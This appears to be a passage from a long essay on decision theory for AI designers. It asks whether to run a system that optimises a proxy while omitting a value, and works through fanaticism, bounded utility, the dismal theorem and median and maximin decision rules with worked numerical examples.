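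A ranking can instead be timid, meaning that it doesn't follow the steps beyond some point. Once a loss is large enough, a slight reduction in its probability outweighs any increase in its size. The bounded function M − 1 is timid in this way. If x ends at 20, it ranks a 9.9% chance that y disappears completely above a 10% chance that all but a millionth of it does. That is easy to accept for a value like diversity, since a millionth of it is hardly worth having, but much harder for suffering, where a timid designer would accept any increase in the number of victims to make the risk slightly smaller. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of timidity about losses, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

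The last possibility is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Designers could then agree that every step makes things worse and still run the system at the end. But they would have no consistent ranking of their options, and their choice could depend on which two they compared.

Timid rankings also depend on events that nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit and distant galaxies already contain a great deal of it, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost no value. Likewise, if value has a lower limit and enough suffering has already happened elsewhere, destroying something precious here does almost no harm.

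Reckless people also face a problem, because they must prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite gain. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend nearly everything searching for infinite value and won't stop until they are completely certain that the search will fail.

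Beckstead and Thomas show that designers can't avoid recklessness just by concluding that utility is probably bounded. Suppose designers give 99% of their credence to the utility function M − 1 and 1% to 1 − 1/M. Suppose they also rank gambles by expected utility, as both functions do, and never go against a ranking that the two share. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the designers' own utility function is a weighted sum of the two, with both weights above zero. Since 1 − 1/M falls without limit, so does the sum. This holds for any positive weights, so changing the common scale doesn't help.

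People can avoid this conclusion by not using expected utility to handle uncertainty about values. For example, they could follow whichever function they find most likely, but then they would ignore a rival function even if they gave it 49% credence.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept the reckless conclusion. In its main example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Most people find it absurd to choose the second charity if its chance of success is, say, one in 10^100.

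Wilkinson doesn't trust this reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These findings support the modest version of the argument, whether or not they apply to chances of one in 10^100, because designers with a 1% or 5% credence in a serious loss may be inclined to treat that credence as zero.

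One of Wilkinson's arguments starts from the idea that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when we double every payoff. People who reject fanaticism must either give up this idea or let their judgements change drastically when a probability changes by an imperceptible amount. Wilkinson assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value in all lives, so another identical life always adds the same amount. This makes the argument stronger for lives saved than for a value like diversity, where there may not always be a further loss that is equally bad.

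Wilkinson's last argument uses the principle of stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you reject fanaticism and judge that some long shot is no better than a safe option. Now consider the Indus Valley, home to a Bronze Age civilisation that historians know little about. Wilkinson shows that the right kind of uncertainty about how much good or bad happened there can make the long shot stochastically dominant once you add that uncertain amount to both options. The principle then requires you to prefer the long shot, even though you know that if archaeologists settled what happened there, you would go back to thinking it no better, whatever they found.

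Russell replies that the premises of this argument contradict each other. Wilkinson relies on a principle that rules out such predictable changes of mind. Combined with stochastic dominance, that principle implies that fanaticism is false.

Russell finds a similar problem with the claim that distant events should be irrelevant, which Beckstead and Thomas use against timidity. In lottery W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, creating 2 happy lives if this happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y use the same flips plus a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's number. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Taken separately, X and Y each have a ½ chance of creating 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7, and so on, so W is better than either of them. If distant lotteries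 are irrelevant, it should be better to have W both here and in a distant galaxy than to have X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W, so the two arrangements create the same number of lives however the coins land.

Restricted forms of these principles still support fanaticism. Russell proves that a set of plausible assumptions, including stochastic dominance and the irrelevance of distant events that are already certain, implies fanaticism about gains, about losses, or about both. One of his models shows how fanaticism about losses can hold without fanaticism about gains. It gives n happy lives a utility of −2^−n, which never exceeds zero however large n is. If we extend the formula to unhappy lives by making n negative, utility falls without limit. Ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024 and twenty have about −1,050,000, so the certainty of ten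 is better than a one in a thousand chance of twenty. The function 1 − 1/M also has limited gains and unlimited losses.

Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and finds every consistent view strange. It is therefore uncertain whether the fanatical version of the argument about omitted values works. The modest version doesn't depend on whether fanaticism is true, because people who reject fanaticism can still act on a credence of 10%.

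### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and several philosophers have recently defended versions of the idea. Designers could then dismiss the pebbles on the beach. But a credence of 5% to 30% is above any sensible threshold, so the modest version of the argument would still hold.

The simplest rule ignores every outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. With a threshold of 1%, a 5% credence that η (the inverse of the elasticity of substitution) lies between 1.5 and 2.5 counts in full. If we divide that range into ten equally likely parts, each has a credence of 0.5%, so the rule ignores them all. Dividing any other outcome finely enough has the same effect.

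They repair the rule by instead ignoring the extremes of the whole distribution, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1%, we set aside the best 1% and the worst 1% of results and average the rest. In the earlier example, where beliefs about η follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this reduces the expected marginal value from 1,417 to about 740 when y is 0.01, and from 2.3 × 10^16 to about 5 × 10^10 when y is one millionth. The reduced value for one millionth is still more than 50,000 times what it would be if η were certainly 1. The repaired rule removes the influence of the most extreme hypotheses, but uncertainty about η still matters a great deal.

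The repaired rule gives odd results near the threshold. It rates a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold as no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. Designers following the rule would rather risk losing everything than risk losing something trivial, if the first risk is just below the threshold and the second just above it. The rule also still permits some long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 probability of a large enough prize can justify giving up any certain gain.

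Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, avoids choosing a threshold. People who care about the total value in the world are very unsure how much it already contains. As in the Indus Valley example, adding this uncertainty to every option can make a gamble stochastically dominant, and people are then required to take it. This happens less easily when the gamble is better only because of a tiny probability of an extreme result, and people may accept or refuse such gambles. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that in a wide range of cases people are still required to take a gamble when the probability is one in a billion. A credence of 5% is fifty million times larger. But Tarsney's results assume that the value at stake adds to the value already in the world, which may not be true of an essential value.

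### A robot that follows its 1% theory

The firefighting robot in the paper by Szabo and colleagues enters the right room because of a theory of strict duties in which it has only 1% credence. Four people live behind the left door, with a 50% chance that they are at home, and one person has collapsed behind the right door. The utilitarian theory recommends going left, which would save two people on average. But the expected score is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, because the theory of strict duties contributes 90 points in favour of the right room and the utilitarian theory contributes only 0.99 in favour of the left.

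Szabo and colleagues turn this into a general definition. A group of theories is dominant if a decision rule ranks the actions just as it would with that group alone, but would rank them differently with only the remaining theories. A rule is k-fanatical, for some k below 0.5, if we can start with any theories and actions and add new theories, with a total credence of at most k, so that the new theories are dominant. A rule that is k-fanatical for every such k, however small, is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

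They prove that maximising expected value is Pascalian, because a theory with a tiny credence can dominate if its scores are large enough. Maximin is Pascalian too, since it ignores credences. For each action, a trimmed mean drops the theories with the lowest and highest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. It is not fanatical for credences up to k, but it is for any credence above k. With k at 0.1, the robot drops the theory of duties and enters the left room. The last rule compares median scores, with each theory weighted by its credence, and is not fanatical for any k.

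The proof for expected value assumes that theories can assign scores of any size. If the loss has a limit, a small enough credence cannot dominate. Dominance is also not always a fault. When a doctor treats someone who has a 30% chance of being ill, the hypothesis of illness dominates in this sense, and most patients would want it to. Szabo and colleagues leave open how low a credence must be before its dominance is a problem.

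### The price of a median rule

We can test these rules on the running example, using 1 − 1/M as the utility function if y is essential. Leaving the world alone scores zero, so under each rule we run the system when the score in the table is positive.

| Credence that y is essential | Expected value | Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.7 | +9 | +9 |
| 10% | −14 | +9 | +9 |
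| 11% | −16 | −16 | +9 |
| 30% | −60 | −60 | +9 |
| 49% | −104 | −104 | +9 |
| 51% | −109 | −109 | −223 |

The median rule ignores a 30% credence in catastrophe as completely as a 1% credence, and would do so even if the loss were 223 million instead of 223. Once designers have more than 50% credence in one hypothesis, the others have no influence, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. In this example, though, trimming makes the score fall from +9 to −16 when the credence in catastrophe rises only from 10% to 11%.

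The rules also disagree when there are more than two hypotheses. In the earlier table of five values of η, the largest value, 2, had a credence of 5%. With the floor at one millionth, the expected loss was 50,204. The trimmed mean drops the hypothesis that η is 2 and gives a loss of about 215. The median loss is 2. Designers who use the median would conclude that the omission hardly matters, even though they have a 15% credence that the loss is at least 1,998 units.

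A moral parliament may protect minority views better. In this proposal, developed by Toby Ord and Toby Newberry, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain before they vote. If the view that y is essential has 30% credence, its delegates would lose a simple vote on whether to run the system, as they do under the median rule. But they could offer support on other matters in return for an objective that includes y. If growing both goods takes no extra resources, the majority loses nothing by agreeing. The outcome depends on how the delegates bargain, which the proposal doesn't fully settle.

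### Unlimited stakes on the other side

If a tiny credence in an unlimited loss counts against running the system, a tiny credence in an unlimited gain should count in favour. x may be far more valuable than anyone suspects, or the system might prevent some other disaster, in which case not running it also risks an unlimited loss. Tarsney notes that when an option has some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss, we cannot use expected value to compare it with anything else. Designers who let any credence count, however small, therefore could not use expected value to decide whether to run the system.

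With finite stakes, the two sides rarely cancel exactly. Beckstead and Thomas treat cases where reckless theories cancel out as highly exceptional. An opposing hypothesis also needs some plausibility, as in the nail factory example. An extra gain with a credence of one in a million must be at least 11 million units to matter as much as a 5% credence in a loss of 223 units.

The reply is stronger when the extra gains are realistic. Suppose a more productive system raises total resources to 200 units instead of 20. If y is perfectly substitutable, the gain rises from 9 to 99. If y is essential with an elasticity of 1, the additional x partly makes up for the lack of y, and under 1 − 1/M the loss falls from 223 to about 70. The break-even credence rises from 4% to 59%. With 2,000 units it would be 98%. Lower floors make the system harder to justify and larger gains make it easier, so we need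 a reason to take one to its limit while holding the other fixed. But with an elasticity of ½, additional x barely helps. The loss stays at about 500,000, and the break-even credence is only 0.2% even with 2,000 units.

Leaving the world alone may be dangerous too. Suppose that without the system, y might fall to one millionth while x stays at 1. Then M would be 0.001, and the loss under 1 − 1/M would be 999. This is worse than the 223 lost by running the system, because people would have less x. If the chance of this fall is 10%, the break-even credence rises from 4% to about 7%, and if the chance is 20%, the break-even credence is about 29%. If the chance is above roughly 22%, running the system is better than leaving the world alone at every credence, even though the system is certain to drive y to its floor.

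## Does the argument survive if utility is bounded?

The fanatical version of the argument relies on an unlimited loss, so a lower bound on utility would block it and resolve the pebbles-on-the-beach case. Decision theorists also have reasons for bounding utility that are unrelated to omitted values.

### A gamble worse than all its outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game with the payoffs of Russell's lottery W, but in dollars instead of happy lives. The game pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Few people would pay much to play, perhaps because each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. But if the prizes are units of utility, that explanation fails, because utility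 already measures how much each prize matters.

Beliefs about a floor can have the same structure. Suppose y is essential, utility is 1 − 1/M with M = √(xy), and the system leaves x at 20. Designers have a credence of ½ that the floor of y is 1/80, ¼ that it is 1/320, ⅛ that it is 1/1,280, and so on. When y is at its floor, M is ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the corresponding losses are 1, 3, 7 and so on. Every possible loss is finite, but the expected loss is ½ + ¾ + ⅞ + …, which is infinite. These beliefs are not obviously extreme, since the total credence in floors below one millionth is less than 1%.

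Under ln M, the same beliefs give an expected loss of only about 1.4, but some beliefs with floors that fall much faster make that loss infinite too. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Menger with proving in 1934 that every unbounded utility function has a gamble of this kind.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that such preferences are troubling because, for people who have them, no possible outcome is exactly as good as the gamble, not because of infinite utility as such. In the example, the uncertain floor is worse than every floor it could turn out to be. These preferences also violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, if you would prefer A to B whichever possibility you learned was true, you should prefer A now, even if there are infinitely many possibilities.

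Suppose two AI systems threaten different values, and designers hold the beliefs above about each system's floor, treating the two floors as independent. If the designers learned the first system's floor, they would know its loss was finite and would prefer it to the second system, whose expected loss is infinite. They would do so whatever the floor turned out to be, so the principle requires them to prefer the first system even before they learn it. But the same reasoning about the second system's floor requires them to prefer the second system.

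Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, find a related problem. With gambles like the St Petersburg game, coherence can force people to prefer one of two gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

Leonard Savage's standard axioms for decisions under uncertainty imply that utility is bounded. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes this to the assumptions that the world divides into infinitely many possibilities, each with some probability, and that people can rank every assignment of outcomes to those possibilities. These assignments include St Petersburg gambles, which an unbounded utility function cannot handle.

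We could change the axioms instead. *utility need not be bounded* attributes the problem to how they treat infinite games and revises Savage's system to permit unbounded utility. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives such gambles infinite values of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it. This requires giving up the continuity axiom, which implies that a small enough chance of a bad outcome cannot cancel a definite advantage. Changing the axioms may make unbounded utility coherent, but it does not help designers who want to avoid fanaticism. If the expected loss is infinite when y is essential, even a one-in-a-trillion credence that y is essential contributes an infinite loss.

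### What a bound costs

Bounding utility also has drawbacks. It leads to timidity, where a slight reduction in the probability of a loss can outweigh any increase in its size, and it makes desperate gambles attractive when things are already bad.

Neth uses a bounded function called the sigmoid. If people care about the total t of happiness and beauty, their utility is

σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

which lies between 0 and 1. A total of −5 has a utility of about 0.007. A 2% chance of a total of 0, with a 98% chance of −1,000,000, has an expected utility of 0.01. Someone with this function would therefore take the gamble, because things can hardly get worse than −5 on the sigmoid scale.

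If utility increases with a total that can fall forever, a lower bound forces it to flatten out somewhere, so that further losses reduce it by less. This can be avoided for goods whose amounts stop at zero, because utility can fall more and more steeply until the amount reaches zero and still be finite there, as √M is. According to Millner, Kenneth Arrow proved that if utility rises with the payoff, never gets steeper as it rises and has a lower bound, expected utility exists for every gamble with a finite expected payoff. Designers who worry about losses therefore need a lower bound but may not need an upper one.

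In the power family used earlier, (M^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), utility has a lower bound only when the risk aversion θ is below 1. The bound is −10 at θ = 0.9 and −100 at θ = 0.99. Many economists think θ is above 1, so they can't both use this formula and assume that utility has a lower bound.

### The dismal theorem

Climate economists had to face this choice after Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now, when warming might have ruined the economy. Under his assumptions, the answer has no upper limit.

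Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, derives a similar result more simply. Let c be future consumption, with today's level set at 1, and let utility be c^(−θ+1)/(1 − θ), with θ above 1. Marginal utility, the value per unit of a small increase in consumption, is c^(−θ), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. Suppose the probability density of c near zero is proportional to c^k. A smaller k gives a fatter tail, in which the probability of disasters falls more slowly as they get worse.

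To find the expected marginal utility, we multiply the two and add up over all values of c. Near zero, this means finding the area under c^(k−θ), which is finite only if

k + 1 > θ.

If θ is at least k + 1, marginal utility rises faster than the shrinking probabilities can offset, so the expectation is infinite.

For example, let θ be 2 and let c lie between 0 and 1, with density 1.5c^½ in the fat-tailed case and 3c² in the other. The table leaves out consumption below a cut-off and then lowers the cut-off.

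| Cut-off for c | Chance of less, k = ½ | Expected marginal utility, k = ½ | Expected marginal utility, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 27 | 2.97 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 297 | 3.00 |
| 10^−6 | 1 in a billion | 2,997 | 3.00 |

When k is 2, we can ignore the worst outcomes and still get nearly the right answer. When k is ½, each reduction in the cut-off makes the answer about ten times larger, even though the added outcomes are less and less likely.

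Weitzman argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when people learn about risks from experience. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, expected marginal utility is finite. If people have to estimate the spread from past observations, standard statistical methods give a Student's t distribution. It looks almost the same in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre, so expected marginal utility is infinite for any positive θ. More data improve the estimate, but expected marginal utility remains infinite because no finite record shows how often events worse than any in it occur.

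Nordhaus doubts that the tails are fat enough. He estimated k from the largest ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. If k is 3, the expected marginal utility is infinite only if θ is at least 4, which he considers higher than people's usual risk aversion. This is reasonable evidence about wars and depressions, but those disasters struck countries while the world around them still functioned, and nobody has a comparable record of omitted values falling to their floors.

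### An infinite price is not an infinite loss

In the fat-tailed example, expected marginal utility is infinite, but expected utility is −3. The dismal theorem is about the value of the next unit of consumption, whereas the break-even credence depends on the total loss D.

Suppose y is essential, utility is 1 − 1/M, and designers think every floor between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With x at 20, the average of 1/M is about 0.45, so running the system improves expected utility by about 0.55, even though the expected marginal value of y is infinite. Designers should give something up to guarantee a little more y, but they should still run the system if they cannot get that guarantee.

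Millner describes a similar objection by several economists. They argue that if the first unit transferred to the future has infinite value, it follows only that people should transfer more than a tiny amount. Once the future has a guaranteed minimum, a further unit has finite value.

He replies that climate policy cannot guarantee a minimum, because cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely without ruling it out. In his version, consumption falls as a power of the temperature increase T, and the probability density of T falls as 1/T². If damage grows with the square of T, the total expected loss is finite only when θ is below 1.5. With a steeper damage estimate from Weitzman, θ has to be below about 1.15. The total expected loss can therefore be infinite even with ordinary risk aversion, at least if damage keeps growing like this at temperatures nobody has experienced.

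### How bad is zero consumption?

Nordhaus also challenges the utility function. Suppose that for $10 trillion we could deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero if it hit. With θ above 1, we should spend the money even if the probability of impact were 10^−1,000,000. He finds this unrealistic, because societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

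Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, work out which utility functions are suitable when tails are heavy. They prove that expected utility is finite for all possible beliefs only if utility is bounded. For expected marginal utility to be finite too, under standard assumptions about how risk aversion changes with wealth, the area under the curve of absolute risk aversion, −U″/U′, must be finite near zero consumption. This means marginal utility at zero must be finite, because the area measures how far the logarithm of marginal utility rises as consumption falls to zero.

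Exponential utility, 1 − e^(−βc), passes the test that power utility fails, because its marginal utility at zero consumption is only e^β times its marginal utility at today's consumption, c = 1. If β is 2, which makes relative risk aversion 2 at c = 1, an extra unit in the future can never be worth more than about 7.4 times a unit today, whatever people believe about disasters. If β is 10, the limit is about 22,000.

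Ikefuji and colleagues attribute the dismal theorem to combining an incompatible utility function and probability distribution. They add that a formula that works well at ordinary levels of consumption may be unreliable near zero. This is a good reason to distrust power utility there, but it does not show that exponential utility is right. Two utility functions can both give finite answers and still imply different levels of spending.

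The condition on marginal utility is also stricter than designers need for deciding whether to run the system. Under M − 1, the marginal utility of y goes to infinity as y approaches zero, but the total loss never exceeds 1.

### A bound from the value of life

Weitzman himself puts a lower limit d on consumption, below which people die. He links it to the value of a statistical life, which measures the extra consumption people require to accept a small risk of death. When θ is 2, the utility of consumption c is 1/d − 1/c if c is above d, and the utility of death is zero. Life at today's consumption (c = 1) is therefore worth 1/d − 1.

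If people require λq of extra consumption for accepting a small probability q of death, the two sides balance when λq equals q(1/d − 1), since marginal utility is 1 at c = 1. Hence

λ = 1/d − 1.

Studies of ordinary risks suggest that λ is about 100 times a person's yearly consumption, which puts d at about 0.01. If λ is 1,000 times yearly consumption, d is about 0.001. Weitzman expects λ to be much higher for losing civilisation than for losing a single life, and thinks we can hope to know it only to within a factor of ten or so.

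When θ is 2, λ is also the largest possible loss. In the running example, the loss is 223 when the floor is one millionth. If we apply the same limit to 1 − 1/M there, setting λ to 100 reduces the loss to 100 and raises the break-even credence from 4% to 8.3%. Setting λ to 1,000 changes neither figure, because the limit then takes effect only when the floor is below about 5 × 10^−8.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepts that one can remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but objects that the answer then depends on exactly how this is done. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) reports an example in which it is worth paying 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption cannot fall below 0.5% of today's level, but 99% if the limit is one ten-millionth of today's level.

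But a large change in the bound need not change the decision. Conte and Kelly note that eliminating carbon emissions cost about 7.4% of world output in a 2017 version of a standard climate model. Someone willing to pay 10% and someone willing to pay 99% should therefore both recommend cutting emissions to zero.

The answer is also more sensitive to some changes in the bound than to others. Millner adds a constant to consumption before applying the power formula, which keeps utility finite at zero consumption. In his example, raising the constant from 0.001 to 1 lowers the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, while raising it further makes little difference. Unfortunately, Conte and Kelly find that published estimates of the constant range from negative numbers to values far above 1.

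Substitutability matters even when there is no uncertainty about disasters, no fat tail and no infinite loss. The usual climate model multiplies output by a damage factor. Weitzman says this lets extra consumption make up for warming fairly easily, with a limiting elasticity of substitution of 1. If damage is instead subtracted from the utility of consumption, he calculates an elasticity of ½, and the optimal emission cuts in the model are significantly deeper.

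### Bounded people, unbounded society

Even if each person's utility is bounded, the total for a society may not be. Millner gives each person the utility function

−(v + c)^(−φ),

where v is a positive constant and φ is higher for people who are more averse to risk. Nobody's utility is unbounded. If v is 0.1, zero consumption has a utility of −10 for someone whose φ is 1, −100 for someone whose φ is 2, and −1,000,000 for someone whose φ is 6.

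Suppose the share of people at each level of φ is proportional to e^(−φ). At zero consumption, utility is −10^φ, so as φ rises, losses grow faster than the shares shrink, and total utility is negative infinity. The total is already negative infinity when v + c falls to 1/e, where consumption is about 27% of today's level, even though each person's loss is finite.

A real population has a most risk-averse member, so the total loss would be finite. With eight billion people, that person's φ would be around 23, and they alone would account for a large share of the total. The result also depends on adding people's utilities without rescaling them. If we first rescaled everyone's utility to the same range, the average would stay within that range, but we would discard the information that some people have more to lose.

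The same calculation applies to one person whose values are uncertain, if we replace the different people with hypotheses about that person's values. Suppose designers are certain that utility is bounded, but have a credence of ½ that the worst loss is 2, ¼ that it is 4, ⅛ that it is 8, and so on. The expected worst loss is then infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. For it to be finite, designers must either be certain of a figure that the loss does not exceed, or have credences in higher bounds that fall faster than the bounds rise.

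### Harm without compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on arbitrarily large losses does not cover utility functions with a lower bound, because all such functions violate its compactness condition. But optimising a proxy can still do harm under these functions. Suppose utility in Neth's world of happiness and beauty is the sigmoid of their sum. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 0.999. Maximising happiness alone reduces beauty to its minimum of 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, for a utility of 0.986. People who started with 3 of each, for a utility of 0.998, would therefore end up worse off.

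Neth proposes two conditions that explain such cases even if utility is bounded. Minimal Balance requires every best possible state to have at least one omitted attribute above its floor. A system that settles at the maximum of its proxy objective leaves all of them at their floors, so it cannot have reached a best state. The sigmoid example meets this condition because its best state has plenty of beauty.

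Minimal Balance does not imply that people end up worse off than they were. If they started with 2 of each, their utility was 0.982, and maximising happiness raises it to 0.986. Neth's second condition, Actual Balance, makes the comparison with the status quo. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The highest possible total without beauty is 4.25, so the world that starts at 3 of each meets this condition and the world that starts at 2 of each does not.

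Both conditions depend only on how people rank outcomes. They hold for the sigmoid exactly when they hold for the plain sum, because the two give the same ranking. They therefore apply more widely than compactness, which can hold for one function and fail for another that ranks outcomes identically.

In the running example, where the system has 20 units and y falls to one millionth, neither Minimal Balance nor Actual Balance holds if y is perfectly substitutable, because putting everything into x is as good as any other split and better than the status quo. With an elasticity of 2, Minimal Balance holds because an even split is best, but Actual Balance fails because M still rises from 1 to 5. If y is essential, with M = √(xy), both conditions hold whether utility is M − 1, ln M or 1 − 1/M.

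However, y being essential is neither necessary nor sufficient for Actual Balance. If M is x^0.9 × y^0.1, y is essential, but M rises to about 3.7 and Actual Balance fails. If instead the elasticity of substitution is 2 and the system has only the original two units to distribute, moving both into x reduces M from 1 to 0.5, so Actual Balance holds although y is substitutable. Whether running the system does harm depends on substitutability, the resources the system adds, and the floor.

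Neth defends the conditions by comparing attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a good agreement would not leave everyone who is unrepresented with nothing. He also thinks there is usually some reason for the way things are, so removing something completely is likely to do harm. These are plausible presumptions, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who expects the omitted value to be easy to replace will reject Actual Balance.

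The conditions also do not show how large the harm is. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, maximising happiness reduces sigmoid utility by about 0.012 when beauty's floor is 0 and by about 0.994 when it is −10. Actual Balance holds in both cases, though one loss is more than 80 times the other. Designers who are unsure whether the condition holds need to know the size of the loss to decide whether to take the risk.

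### The size of the bound

Suppose running the system gains 9 units if the omitted value is substitutable and causes the worst possible loss if it is essential. The table shows how the choice of whether to run it depends on the size of that loss.

| Worst loss | Break-even credence | Expected change at a credence of 1% | Expected change at a credence of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | +8.8 | +7.2 |
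| 100 | 8.3% | +7.9 | −1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | −1.1 | −91.9 |

With a worst loss of 9, designers should follow whichever hypothesis they think likelier, much as they would if they gave both utility functions the same range. With a worst loss of 1,000, a credence of 1% is enough to stop the system. All three functions are bounded, so knowing that a bound exists helps designers very little.

The bound also determines the break-even credence, so the credence cannot be treated as a separate finding. On this scale, a bound of 100 means that people would accept up to an 8.3% chance of the worst outcome to gain 9 units otherwise. If they would accept no more than 1%, the bound is 891. Estimates from other risks, such as the value of a statistical life, may help set the bound, but a tenfold uncertainty matters a great deal, because a bound between 30 and 300 puts the break-even credence between 23%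 and 2.9%.

A bound on utility limits the influence of improbable hypotheses. Millner cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that if utility is bounded and someone prefers one option to another, changing what happens in sufficiently improbable cases cannot reverse the preference. He concludes that any bound, however low, removes the dismal theorem's effect on policy choices.

That conclusion is too strong for practical purposes, because how improbable a hypothesis must be before designers can ignore it depends on the options and the bound. Suppose the worst loss is 100 units and designers have a credence of 5% that the value is essential. Running the system then has an expected gain of 3.55. A new hypothesis can at most turn a gain of 9 into a loss of 100, a difference of 109, so designers would need a credence of about 3.3% in it to reverse the decision. If they had started with a credence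 of 8% that the value is essential, the expected gain would be only 0.28, and a credence of 0.3% in a new hypothesis could reverse the decision. If the worst loss were a billion units, a credence of one in 100 million that the value is essential would be enough to stop the system.

If designers can name a limit that the loss will not exceed, a bound rules out infinite expected losses and keeps an arbitrarily small credence from settling the decision. The modest version of the argument can still apply. Designers with a credence of 10% that the value is essential should stop the system whether the worst loss is 100 or 1,000. At a credence of 1%, whether they should stop it depends on which of those is the worst loss.

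## What would a maximin design require?

Designers may distrust their credences too much to base a decision on them. Maximin lets them decide without any. They list candidate utility functions, score each option under every candidate, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. If C is the set of candidates, they choose the option a with the largest value of

min u(a), taken over all u in C.

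### When credences are unreliable

The statistician Abraham Wald wrote in 1950 that a worst-case rule seems reasonable when an experimenter has no prior probabilities or does not know them. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) derives a more general rule from assumptions about preferences. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Typically they don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability explains this preference, because black and red would each need less than a 50% chance in urn B, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

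Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a range, perhaps 30% to 70% black, and judge each bet by its worst case within that range. A bet on either colour in urn B has worst-case expected winnings of $30, compared with $50 for urn A.

Standard theory assumes that if you prefer one gamble to another, you will still prefer it after mixing both with any third gamble. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third gamble is equally good whatever the facts are. They also assume that people who are indifferent between two gambles like a mixture of them at least as much. For instance, tossing a coin to pick a colour for urn B gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds. Together with ordinary consistency assumptions, these two assumptions imply that people rank options by their lowest expected utility over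 some set of probability distributions.

Suppose designers can say only that their credence that y is essential lies between 10% and 50%, and that the utility function is ln M if it is essential. Maximising x then changes expected utility by +7.6 at a credence of 10% and by +1.8 at 50%. Both figures are positive, so under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the designers prefer running the system to leaving the world alone. Under maximin, they compare only the scores of +9 and −5.4, and leave the system off. Maximin is the special case in which the range of credences runs from 0 to 100%. The theorem therefore supports some caution about uncertain credences, but it supports maximin only for people who cannot rule out any credence.

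*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects this rule to a less controversial one. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With credences from 1% to 10%, and 1 − 1/M as the function if y is essential, growing both goods beats leaving the world alone at every credence, so both standards favour it. Maximising x gains 6.7 at one end of the range and loses 14 at the other, so the objective standard doesn't rank it against leaving the world alone, and the subjective standard ranks it lower.

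### The three options

The table adds a worst case to the scores for the three options in the running example.

| Option | (x + y)/2 − 1 | 1 − 1/M | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise x | 9 | −223 | −223 |
| Grow both | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

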